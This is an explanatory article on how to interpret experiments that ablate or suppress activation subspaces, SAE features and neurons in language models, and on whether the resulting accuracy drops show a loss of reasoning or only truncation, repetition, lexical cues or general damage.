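# Does suppressing internal activation subspaces degrade reasoning in language models? How to interpret ablation results

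## Activations, subspaces and how they are suppressed

A language model computes each word of its output using long lists of numbers, which researchers can change while the model runs. One common experiment removes a small part of this internal activity and compares the model's test scores with and without it. In several such experiments from 2025 and 2026, accuracy on logical inference or multi-step problems fell sharply, while fluency, factual recall or other skills remained largely intact. The removed part may have been doing the reasoning, but it may also have only carried something the reasoning needed, or removing it may have disturbed the network in a way that affects hard tasks first. Which of these explanations is plausible depends a good deal on the method of removal, and researchers have many to choose from.

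### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

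*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how layers use these vectors. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. So at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at one position and writing to it at another. The layer's other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

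This additive design makes the stream easy to edit. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so an experimenter who edits the stream at layer 20 can change what the first 20 layers wrote without modifying those layers. Different layers can also send information along different directions without interfering with each other, but the stream has a limited number of dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Some sharing of directions looks unavoidable, so removing a direction to suppress one kind of information may well remove other kinds too.

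### Directions and subspaces

Most of this work assumes that the variables a model uses are encoded as directions in its activation space. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual name for this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, and cites earlier work that found such directions for the truth of a statement and for the refusal of a request. If a vector u of length 1 represents a direction, the dot product uᵀh measures how much of the activation h lies along u, and a later layer can recover the variable by computing this dot product.

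A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions. Researchers describe it with a matrix U whose k columns form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each column has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. The number of columns, k, is the rank. Multiplying an activation vector h by Uᵀ gives its k coordinates inside the subspace, and multiplying those coordinates by U gives UUᵀh, the part of h that lies in the subspace. The remainder is (I − UUᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This remainder is at right angles to the subspace.

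The formulas hold for any U, but how U was obtained matters much more for interpretation, and studies obtain it in different ways. Dawes and colleagues had models find paths through small binary trees, and trained linear probes (simple predictors) to recover each node's depth and the distance between two nodes from the activations. They used five directions for distance and one for depth, which gave a subspace of rank six. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the same mathematics problems in eleven languages, averaged the activations for each language, and kept the leading directions along which the averages differ. The rank of this subspace cannot exceed ten because there are only eleven averages.

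Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used neither labels nor contrasts. They adjusted U by gradient descent until a model that kept only that subspace at one layer gave nearly the same answers to logic problems as the intact model. A probe finds information that somebody can decode, which the model need not use; a search that starts from the model's own behaviour ties U more closely to use. (Even here there is a wrinkle: Kean and Boix-Adsera optimised U for keeping and then reused it, unchanged, for removal.)

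The size of an activation is a poor guide to its importance. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that a single coordinate of the residual stream in Qwen3-8B accounts for 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onward, but the late-layer subspaces that preserved logic overlapped with that coordinate no more than chance would predict.

### The formulas, with an example

Suppression is any intervention that weakens or removes part of an activation while the model runs. Ablation is the full-strength kind, which removes the part outright or sets it to a fixed or substitute value. The simplest version is zero ablation:

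h − UUᵀh

This sets all k coordinates inside the subspace to zero and leaves the rest of h alone. Mean ablation fills the gap with an average. If μ is the mean activation over some reference text, the formula is

μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Inside the subspace the activation now has the coordinates of the average, and outside it keeps its own. Retention reverses this and keeps only the subspace:

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

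Everything particular to the current prompt disappears, except what lies inside U.

A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose h = (4, 3, 1), μ = (1, 1, 1), and the subspace has a single direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The amount of h along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so the part of h inside the subspace is 4.8u = (2.88, 3.84, 0). Zero ablation subtracts this part from h, which gives (1.12, −0.84, 1). Mean ablation and retention use h − μ = (3, 2, 0) instead. The amount of h − μ along u is 3.4, so the part inside the subspace is 3.4u = (2.04, 2.72, 0). Mean ablation subtracts this part from h, which gives (1.96, 0.28, 1), and retention adds it to μ, which gives (3.04, 3.72, 1).

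| Intervention | Resulting vector | Amount along u | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 1) | 4.8 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | (1.12, −0.84, 1) | 0 | 4.8 |
| Mean ablation | (1.96, 0.28, 1) | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Retention | (3.04, 3.72, 1) | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The two ablations differ by exactly 1.4u, the amount of u in the average activation. Retention looks mild in this table only because the example has so few dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, retaining a rank-2 subspace overwrites the other 4,094 dimensions, whereas ablating it overwrites only two.

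Experimenters can also remove only part of the component. Punglia and colleagues use h − λUUᵀh, where λ is a dose. At λ = 0.5 the example gives (2.56, 1.08, 1). A dose of 1 deletes the component, while any dose between 0 and 1 only shrinks it, so a later layer could in principle still use it. A negative dose amplifies the component. Their reference setting for the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B uses a dose of 0.3 in the middle layers and −0.3 in the upper ones.

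Suppressing single neurons is a special case in which each column of U picks out one entry of the vector. With u = (0, 1, 0), zero ablation of the example gives (4, 0, 1). Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, suppress the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for a task, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Their vector is the list of neuron activations inside the MLPs instead of the residual stream. Each neuron writes to the stream along a fixed direction. Silencing it removes only its own contribution and leaves whatever other neurons and heads wrote along that direction, while ablating the direction in the stream removes everything written along it. Neurons are also hard to reason about because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of feature, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note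 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### What goes in the gap

Zero is usually not a neutral value for an activation. The typical activity along a direction can be far from zero, and the later layers were trained with that activity present. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean on the current input. It shows that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Accuracy can therefore fall after zero ablation because the mean (the 1.4 in the example) is missing, even though it is constant and holds no information about the current problem. Later layers then receive values unlike any in training, which can break a network by itself.

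Mean ablation requires choosing a set of texts to average over. It deletes the information that varies across that set and preserves whatever stays constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes in general terms. Kean and Boix-Adsera average over a neutral corpus that contains none of their tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, average over altered versions of the task's own prompts. Suppose some part of a subspace encodes the fact that the prompt wants a 1 or a 2 as its answer. The neutral average would remove this information while the task average would keep it, so ablating the same U could make performance collapse in one study and fall modestly in another. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also warns that an average taken separately at each token position can reveal the prompt. If one prompt is longer than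 all the others, the average at its last position is just that prompt's own activation.

The alternative is to replace the removed component with the corresponding component from another prompt. If h′ is the activation on that prompt, the edited vector is h − UUᵀh + UUᵀh′. In the example, h′ = (2, 5, 3) changes the amount along u from 4.8 to 5.2 and gives (4.24, 3.32, 1), a far smaller shift than either ablation in the table. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this method because it lets the experimenter choose what changes. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" encode the language of the prompt, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Using values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using values from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language.

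Han and colleagues use replacement for the same reason, with prompt pairs such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The second prompt has a different right answer, so replacement removes information and also adds information that points to a wrong answer. This added information is unlikely to explain their findings, because they report similar results with mean and zero ablation.

The choice of reference value sometimes makes very little difference in practice. Li and Subramani reran their main experiments on five models with both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 when they removed whole heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 when they removed individual neurons. In *Thinking Sparks!*, however, the feasible versions of mean ablation hardly distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation and treated a large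 drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as too aggressive, because a model pruned with it had to keep more of its components to perform well. These comparisons all concern heads, MLP blocks or neurons, and it is less clear how much the reference value matters for subspaces of the residual stream.

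### Which layers, which tokens, and when

After an edit at one layer, any later layer can write the missing information back. Kean and Boix-Adsera edit one layer at a time, with separate subspaces for 15 depths in each model, and let the remaining layers run normally. Punglia and colleagues edit 18 of 28 layers in the same run. Editing many layers prevents this repair, but each further edit disturbs the network a little more. Experimenters can also pick favourable results unintentionally when they choose which layer to edit. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be optimistic because they chose the best-performing layer for each model without held-out data.

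The choice of which token positions to edit matters because attention heads move information between positions. If the edit covers only the last token of the prompt, a head in a later layer can copy the same information from the unedited residual stream of an earlier token. Kean and Boix-Adsera avoid this by editing every position.

Ablations also differ in timing. A model processes the whole prompt together, stores intermediate results for each prompt token, and generates its answer one token at a time while attending to those stored results. Punglia and colleagues edit every prompt token and stop before generation begins, so the new tokens are not edited but still draw on the altered results from the prompt. Dawes and colleagues leave the ablation on for every pass, through the written reasoning as well as the answer. The two approaches are nearly equivalent for a one-character answer,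 but their effects can differ for a long one, partly because the relevant activity may be brief. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked a reasoning-related feature in each of two Llama models as they solved school mathematics problems. In both models the feature peaked early in the output and decayed quickly, so an edit that began halfway through would have missed most of its activity.

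### One pass or a written chain

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from the text so far to the next token. When a prompt demands an immediate answer, the reasoning has to fit in a single pass. A written chain of thought spreads the work over many passes, and each intermediate step has to be written as a token and read back as ordinary text before the model can use it again, as described in *The Weight of Silence* (2026). A model can also combine the two by doing more reasoning within each written step. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model that made two inferences per written step could reason twice as deep in a chain of the same length.

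Reasoning within a single forward pass can be fragile even when activations are unedited. *Physics of Language Models* tested models trained from scratch on questions about birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% when asked for a year directly. When the models had to identify an intermediate person first, without writing down the name, only the largest (8 billion parameters) reached about 50%. Putting 500 tokens of background text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing. An ability this sensitive to extra text will probably not survive much editing of activations, whichever part is edited.

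Writing out a chain of reasoning can either reduce or compound the damage from an ablation. Once a correct intermediate result is written, it re-enters the model as an ordinary token at the bottom layer, below the edited layer, and later passes can use it. But an ablation that stays on throughout acts hundreds of times instead of once. If each of 300 tokens carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal error, only about 5% of chains would finish correctly. Errors also change the text, which changes all later activations. Probes in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) suggest that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same content in another style, so even an ablation that only rewords the chain may leave the model working from unfamiliar text.

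Dawes and colleagues ablated the tree-distance directions in two 14-billion-parameter models and tested them on school mathematics problems that the intact models had solved. The reasoning model lost 5.49 points of accuracy, compared with 2.75 when a random subspace of the same rank was ablated. The chat model, which writes much shorter chains, lost 33.77 points, compared with 6.23 for the random subspace. The reasoning model's longer chains may have helped it compensate for the ablation, but these results don't settle the question because the chat model was also weaker to begin with (76.4% intact accuracy against 91.0%). Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's larger loss to a more fragile and more concentrated computation.

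Their tree experiments include a measurement that separates the two effects better. Besides letting the ablated model write its own answer, they feed it the correct answer token by token and record how much its scores for those tokens change. Mistakes can't accumulate because the model's own output never enters the text.

Accuracy scores can also hide or distort how an intervention changes a model's written reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) could detect from activations, with over 90% accuracy and before the first reasoning token, whether a model would call an external tool. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision usually made the written reasoning longer, with text that went against the new decision or rationalised it. If an experiment caps answer length, longer reasoning can lead to a wrong answer only because it was cut off. Punglia and colleagues capped answers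 at 512 tokens, which cut off 78.8% of Telugu answers even without an intervention. In 112 of their 407 combinations of setting and language, the intervention changed the cut-off rate by more than five percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about where the reasoning in a written chain of thought takes place. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the competing predictions. If the visible text carries the reasoning, changing the text should have the strongest effect on the answer. If hidden states carry it, changing activations should alter the reasoning even where the text is partial, absent or unfaithful. Kean and Boix-Adsera avoid the dispute by switching off the models' thinking mode and studying one conditional inference at a time, which they regard as an atomic component of reasoning. They leave open whether successive steps of a long chain would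 reuse the subspace they found or use new ones.

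## What a fall in accuracy shows: necessity and its limits

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems, but only 10% after researchers suppress a subspace. The usual conclusion is that the model needs this subspace for reasoning. This is a claim of necessity, and it follows from the fall only with the help of three premises:

1. The intervention removed what the researchers meant to remove.
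2. The score measures reasoning, as opposed to the format of the answer or the reading of the question.
3. An equally large disturbance elsewhere in the network would do less harm.

If all three are true, the model needs this part for these prompts, at this layer, under this intervention. Each of these qualifications can matter. A model that fails at word problems without the part may still solve logic puzzles. The same direction may carry something else at another layer, and a failure after zero ablation may disappear with mean ablation. Showing that a part is necessary also doesn't show what it does. For example, a subspace that carries the numbers in a question is necessary for arithmetic even if all the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

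Accuracy scores are easy to misread because a correct answer requires several abilities at once. Suppose a model reads the question correctly 95% of the time, reasons correctly 80% of the time, and formats its answer correctly 95% of the time. If these are independent, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 72%. Halving the success rate of either reasoning or formatting alone would lower accuracy to about 36%. Changing the answer labels without changing the problem can distinguish some of these cases. On questions with four options, a model that had lost only its reasoning should still guess right about a quarter of the time, so a much lower score suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable.

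### What suppressing a feature removes

Many studies of reasoning choose what to suppress with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, often tens of thousands of them, nearly all zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

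Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, the matching z is that feature's current strength, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises the total strength of the features or allows only a fixed number to be active at once. Researchers hope this penalty or limit will make each feature represent a single concept, which individual neurons often do not.

To suppress feature i, an experimenter subtracts its contribution, scaled by a chosen strength s:

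h − s·zᵢdᵢ

Feature suppression differs from ablating the direction dᵢ because it can remove too little or too much. The example activation (4, 3, 1) had an amount of 4.8 along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose an SAE has a feature with exactly this direction, and its strength on this activation is 3. Suppression with s = 1 subtracts 3u, which leaves 1.8 along u. The remainder comes from the constant, from other features whose directions overlap with u, or from whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. With s = 2, the amount along u falls below zero, to −1.2. The experimenter can't tell from the formula alone whether suppression removed too little or too much, and has to measure the edited activation.

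### A 49-point fall on mathematics problems

One of the largest reported falls in accuracy comes from *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. The researchers gave models 1,000 school math word problems from the GSM8K training set, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to answer directly. They ranked SAE features by how much their activation at the first generated token differed between the two instructions. In Qwen3-4B, they then suppressed the top 25 features at layer 29, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its chain of thought.

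The model was tested on GSM8K, GPQA and a single task from Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult problems. The BBH task is to work out how three objects relate to one another. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with suppression | Average tokens, before and after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
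| GSM8K | 34.5% | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421, 479 |
| BBH (one task) | 83.2% | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458, 401 |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510, 476 |

The researchers conclude that the features contribute to reliable reasoning. They add that the model kept writing long answers while its accuracy collapsed, so length alone is not enough for correct reasoning. They connect the small rise on GPQA with chain-of-thought prompting not helping this model there in the first place.

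The answer lengths suggest a less interesting explanation for part of the GSM8K result. Intact GPQA answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, so nearly all of them probably ran into a limit of about 512 tokens. This would also explain why the model scored 18.8%, well below the 25% it could get by guessing. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, an average of 479 tokens means that most of the suppressed answers ran out of room. Suppose the answers that did finish averaged 370 tokens in both conditions. Then about 64% of the intact answers finished, but only about 23% of the suppressed ones, and unfinished answers alone could account for most of the fall. (An answer that rambles until it hits the limit may well have lost its reasoning too, but the score can't show this.)

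The BBH result is better evidence. Answer lengths on this task varied far too much for a 512-token limit, and suppression shortened them, yet accuracy fell by 36 points.

If the 25 features only switched the model into step-by-step reasoning, suppressing them should return it to roughly its direct-answer accuracy. The suppressed model scored more than 20 points below that on both GSM8K and BBH. So the intervention removed something that direct answers also need, left the model writing step-by-step reasoning that led it to wrong answers, or damaged the model more generally.

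Researchers need a matched control, such as suppressing 25 other features with similar activity, to distinguish a specific loss from general damage. The study reports no such control for suppression, but it does report a random-feature control for amplification in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Amplifying one selected feature in that model raised direct-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, while amplifying randomly chosen features gave an average of 26.1% over ten runs. This is good evidence that the selected feature can trigger useful step-by-step answers, but it doesn't tell us much about whether Qwen3-4B would have stayed accurate with 25 other features suppressed.

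The comparison across benchmarks is also limited because the researchers calibrated the strength of suppression separately for each dataset, so the three rows of the table do not show the same intervention applied to three tasks. We can't conclude from the GPQA result that the intervention doesn't reduce accuracy on science questions, because the strength may have been different and the score without suppression was already below chance.

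Other measurements in the study suggest what such features might do. In a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, the Llama feature was more active under step-by-step prompting than under direct prompting (mean peak activation 0.10 versus 0.01). Among the step-by-step answers, however, its activation barely correlated with correctness (−0.02). Amplifying it changed the most likely first token from an answer-like number or symbol to "Let", a common opening for an explanation. The researchers therefore describe the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. A model could need a feature like this to start an explanation, even if the feature plays no part in the inferences that follow.

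### Repetitive text and missing answers

Other experiments measure how the text changes instead of how many answers are right. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They picked the three SAE features at layer 13 with the largest total activation on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They then suppressed these features one at a time, only while the model was writing its reasoning.

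Suppressing the features reduced the share of responses with a final answer in the required box to 0% for two of them and 10% for the third. The model also used much less LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Suppressing feature 28634 made outputs 454% longer and reduced lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) by 63%. It also added 34 phrases like "wait" and "let me" per 1,000 tokens, whereas suppressing feature 4416 removed 19.

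Cheng and colleagues infer that reasoning and formal output share the same features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by extending its reasoning. A simpler account is that the model got stuck in loops. A model that never finishes its reasoning never boxes an answer. Its output grows, and if the loop consists of ordinary words, the density of LaTeX falls. Lexical diversity also falls, partly from the repetition and partly because longer texts reuse more of their words. All of these symptoms would appear whether or not the model could still work out the next step. The study doesn't report accuracy under suppression, and it doesn't suppress comparison features.

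Repetition is also a common result of strong interventions. As a control, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) strongly suppressed random SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B. Lexical diversity fell to 65% of its normal level, and only 13.2% of the completions counted as intact, meaning they had no repeated five-token sequence and a reasonable variety of words. An automatic detector of broken text flagged only 8.5% of the same completions, so a study that relied on it would have missed most of the damage. The effect also depended on the prompt. Suppressing pairs of selected features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions mostly readable, but every pair ruined an explanation of how an engine works.

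Cheng and colleagues chose features by total activation, which makes general damage more likely. This method selects strong, frequent features whether or not they are related to reasoning. Feature 4416 reached an activation of about 75 on the easy problems, while the average across the 20 most active features was about 9. Removing such a large component changes the residual stream greatly. The results show that the model needs these features to finish its responses in the usual form, but not that it needs them to reason.

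### Removing hesitation with little loss of accuracy

Another experiment on the same model shows how misleading the length and wording of an answer can be. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) wanted to isolate what reasoning training had changed in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. At each layer, they took the MLP from before this training and added an adapter, a small network that learns to supply the difference between the old MLP and the new one. Like an SAE, an adapter consists of sparse features. Each feature represents part of the change that training made, and the 28 adapters have about 229,000 features in total.

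Hu and colleagues used this replica to study hesitation. They found 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and another 811 that respond almost exclusively to fixed positions in the chat format. Together these are about 2.5% of all features. Removing them reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and cut response length by more than half. On AMC23, the competition Cheng and colleagues used to choose their features, the average length fell from about 7,200 to 3,200 tokens.

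Accuracy stayed the same on AMC23, on GPQA and on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25, the hardest of the mathematics tests. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. Hesitation may matter more on very hard problems, but this result is weak evidence for that.

These figures come from the replica. To suppress the same features in the original model, Hu and colleagues added a negated version of the adapter. At full strength this made the output incoherent, so they used half strength. Responses again became shorter, but accuracy fell more than it had in the replica. They call this method cruder and say the model still performs well. The claim that removing hesitation barely reduces accuracy is therefore well supported for the replica but less so for the original model.

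They also examined why the model writes "Wait". In one AIME problem, the model had correctly concluded that the answer was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". They traced this prediction back through the network and found no meaningful contribution from the token "70" and no adapter features that checked the answer. At least in the parts of the model that training had changed, "Wait" seemed more like an automatic continuation than a response to doubt. The unchanged parts might still do some checking, which this method would not detect.

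Response length and the frequency of "wait" are poor measures of how much reasoning an ablation removes. By those measures, Hu and colleagues removed more than half of the model's reasoning, but accuracy fell much less. A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the removed features were specific to reasoning either, because features with no obvious connection to reasoning can also matter for accuracy. The full replica averaged 55.2% over four benchmarks. Removing about 16,200 features related to reasoning phrases and stages lowered this by 2.9 points and shortened responses by 4,422 tokens. Removing about 84,700 general language features shortened responses by 2,240 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, a smaller effect per feature but nearly the same in total.

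The number of features removed is a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbs a network. A model can lose thousands of adapter features across 28 layers and keep its accuracy, but losing one SAE feature at layer 13 leaves it unable to finish an answer. The model likely tolerates the first intervention because removing adapter features moves each MLP part of the way back to how it worked before reasoning training, when the model already functioned. Subtracting a dominant SAE feature is probably more harmful because it gives the later layers activations unlike those they normally receive.

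### Directions from contrasting questions

Researchers can also look for a reasoning direction without an SAE, by comparing questions that require reasoning with questions that require memory. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this for four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their reasoning set included GSM8K and its multilingual version, and their memory set included PopQA, which asks for facts about named people and things. They divided another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, using scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o for how much reasoning each question required. The published version reports that human ratings correlated strongly with these scores.

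At each layer they took the activation at the last token of every question and subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average:

r = (mean over reasoning questions) − (mean over memory questions)

They call the resulting directions Linear Reasoning Features. Ablating one is the rank-1 case of zero ablation, with r scaled to length 1. Their main experiments instead add a multiple of the direction, h + αr. This moves every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between prompts. With α = −1, it would move the average activation for reasoning questions to the average for memory questions.

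Positive values of α improved most reasoning scores. Llama-3-8B rose from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, and Gemma-2-9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. Negative values lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which reuses GSM8K problems with the numbers and other details changed. They lowered accuracy less on GSM8K itself, where a small negative value raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and answered them partly from memory.

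Accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro improved as α became more negative, which general damage would not normally cause. The direction clearly affects something that matters differently for the two kinds of question, but this doesn't have to be reasoning. For example, a shift towards short factual answers would also raise accuracy on factual questions while lowering it on calculations.

Subtracting averages captures every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to reasoning. Suppose reasoning questions differ from memory questions along three perpendicular directions: by 1 unit for reasoning, 2 units for numbers in the text, and 2 units for length. Then r = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and the unit direction is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Ablating this direction from an activation with only the reasoning component, (1, 0, 0), gives (8/9, −2/9, −2/9). This leaves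 89% of the reasoning component in place and adds false information about numbers and length, so a fall in accuracy would be very weak evidence about reasoning.

Hong and colleagues argue that their direction reflects more than wording, because it separates the two kinds of question across subjects, formats and languages. This rules out explanations that depend on particular English words, but not those that depend on other features reasoning questions share, such as the numbers in arithmetic problems, which appear in German as well as in English. The two kinds of question can also differ in difficulty. Without any intervention, Llama-3-8B scored 41.1% on the memory half of MMLU-Pro and 24.2% on the reasoning half.

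Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how far such explanations can go, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. When mathematics problems from MATH-500 were compared with PopQA questions, prompt length alone identified the type of question with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi then assembled 400 questions from four datasets, with similar lengths in both groups. Accuracy from length alone fell to 65%, but a classifier given only the words of the question still reached 96%. A single direction in the model's activations reached 99.75%, the same as a classifier using all 1,024 dimensions. So the direction separates the groups almost perfectly, but vocabulary alone separates them almost as well.

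The same experiment shows that good separation doesn't determine which direction to ablate. Nabi computed one direction from the difference between the groups' averages and another by training a classifier. In the middle layers both separated the groups almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them fell to about 0.73 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). If an activation lies entirely along one of two such directions, ablating the other leaves 1 − 0.73², or about 47%, of the original amount along the first.

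Further training also moves the direction. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the new direction had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the old one, although the groups remained just as easy to separate. Ablating the old direction in the new model would leave about 80% of an activation along the new one. A null result could mean only that the experimenter had removed an outdated direction, and a fall in accuracy could come from whatever now lies along the old direction.

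A direction can also carry information that has no detectable influence on behaviour. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes a direction from which a probe could read a problem's difficulty. The experimenters pushed activations along this direction, a random direction, and a direction perpendicular to the first, at strengths from −3 to 3. The effects were statistically indistinguishable, and the average length of the reasoning stayed within 5% throughout. If a contrast between reasoning and memory questions picks up difficulty in this form, removing that part may do no harm. The contrast could just as easily pick up something the model uses, such as the question's topic, and only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

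### Reasoning or its usual words

SAE features have the same problem when researchers select them by comparing their activity on reasoning text and ordinary text. Reasoning text is full of words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that detects one of these words will be much more active on reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from general web text.

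The first test inserted a few of the tokens most associated with a feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range is generous because it includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. With only large effects counted, the range for the three main models is 23% to 66%. Even so, a few tokens were often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature.

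For 248 of the features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning texts to keep their meaning but remove the activation. It found both kinds of counterexample for every feature. Many features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given". None met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature, but that definition is strict. A feature that tracks reasoning quite well in ordinary text might still fail when a model has up to ten rounds to find exceptions.

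Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose half of the signal in reasoning text is a fixed cue, with strength 1 along a single direction. The other half varies from text to text and spreads evenly over 100 directions, with each coordinate typically about 0.1. One common sparsity penalty, with weight λ, shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, but the varying half keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The SAE therefore discards nearly everything except the cue, even in this idealised model where it already has all the right directions.

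Models may still have internal representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that the relevant information could be spread over many features, in which case testing them one at a time would miss it. A set of 25 features, or a subspace that an optimiser finds directly, might capture what no single feature does. But if the features were all found by contrasting reasoning text with other text, each may detect only a cue that is common in reasoning text, rather than reasoning itself.

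The Qwen3-4B study addressed part of this objection with a test on the Llama feature. The researchers told the model to restate each problem using words like "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but to do no calculations. The feature was less active than under direct prompting, while prompts such as "Explain how" and "Think" activated it at least about as much as the step-by-step instruction. This is fair evidence that the feature doesn't simply detect those connecting words. But it could still respond to an instruction to explain or solve something, which the restatement prompt forbade. The test also covered only one Llama feature, not the 25 Qwen features whose suppression lowered accuracy.

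A feature that responds mainly to wording can still have a large effect on a score. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their top features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% that guessing would give, so those two interventions probably stopped the model from giving usable answers to many questions, whether or not they also impaired its reasoning.

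## General damage that looks like a loss of reasoning

An ablation can lower scores on reasoning tests more than other scores even if the removed part does no reasoning. If a problem takes ten correct steps, a small rise in the error rate at each step lowers the score much more than it would on a single-step question. A small disturbance can also change the answer to a question the model barely gets right. Ablation can also damage the network more generally, because the network can depend on a handful of very large values and may respond badly to activations unlike those that occurred in training.

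### Small errors over many steps

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 98% of individual steps right, and an ablation lowers this to 90% for every kind of step, whether the model has to recall a fact, copy a number or draw an inference. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of getting a whole problem with n steps right falls from 0.98ⁿ to 0.90ⁿ.

| Steps | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Points lost |
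|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 72.9% | 21.2 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 34.9% | 46.8 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 35.9 |

Accuracy falls by 8 points on a one-step question and from about 82% to 35% on a ten-step problem. The ablation damaged every kind of step equally, but someone who compared only these two drops might conclude that it had removed an ability specific to multi-step reasoning. On very long problems the drop in points shrinks again, because the intact model often fails them too.

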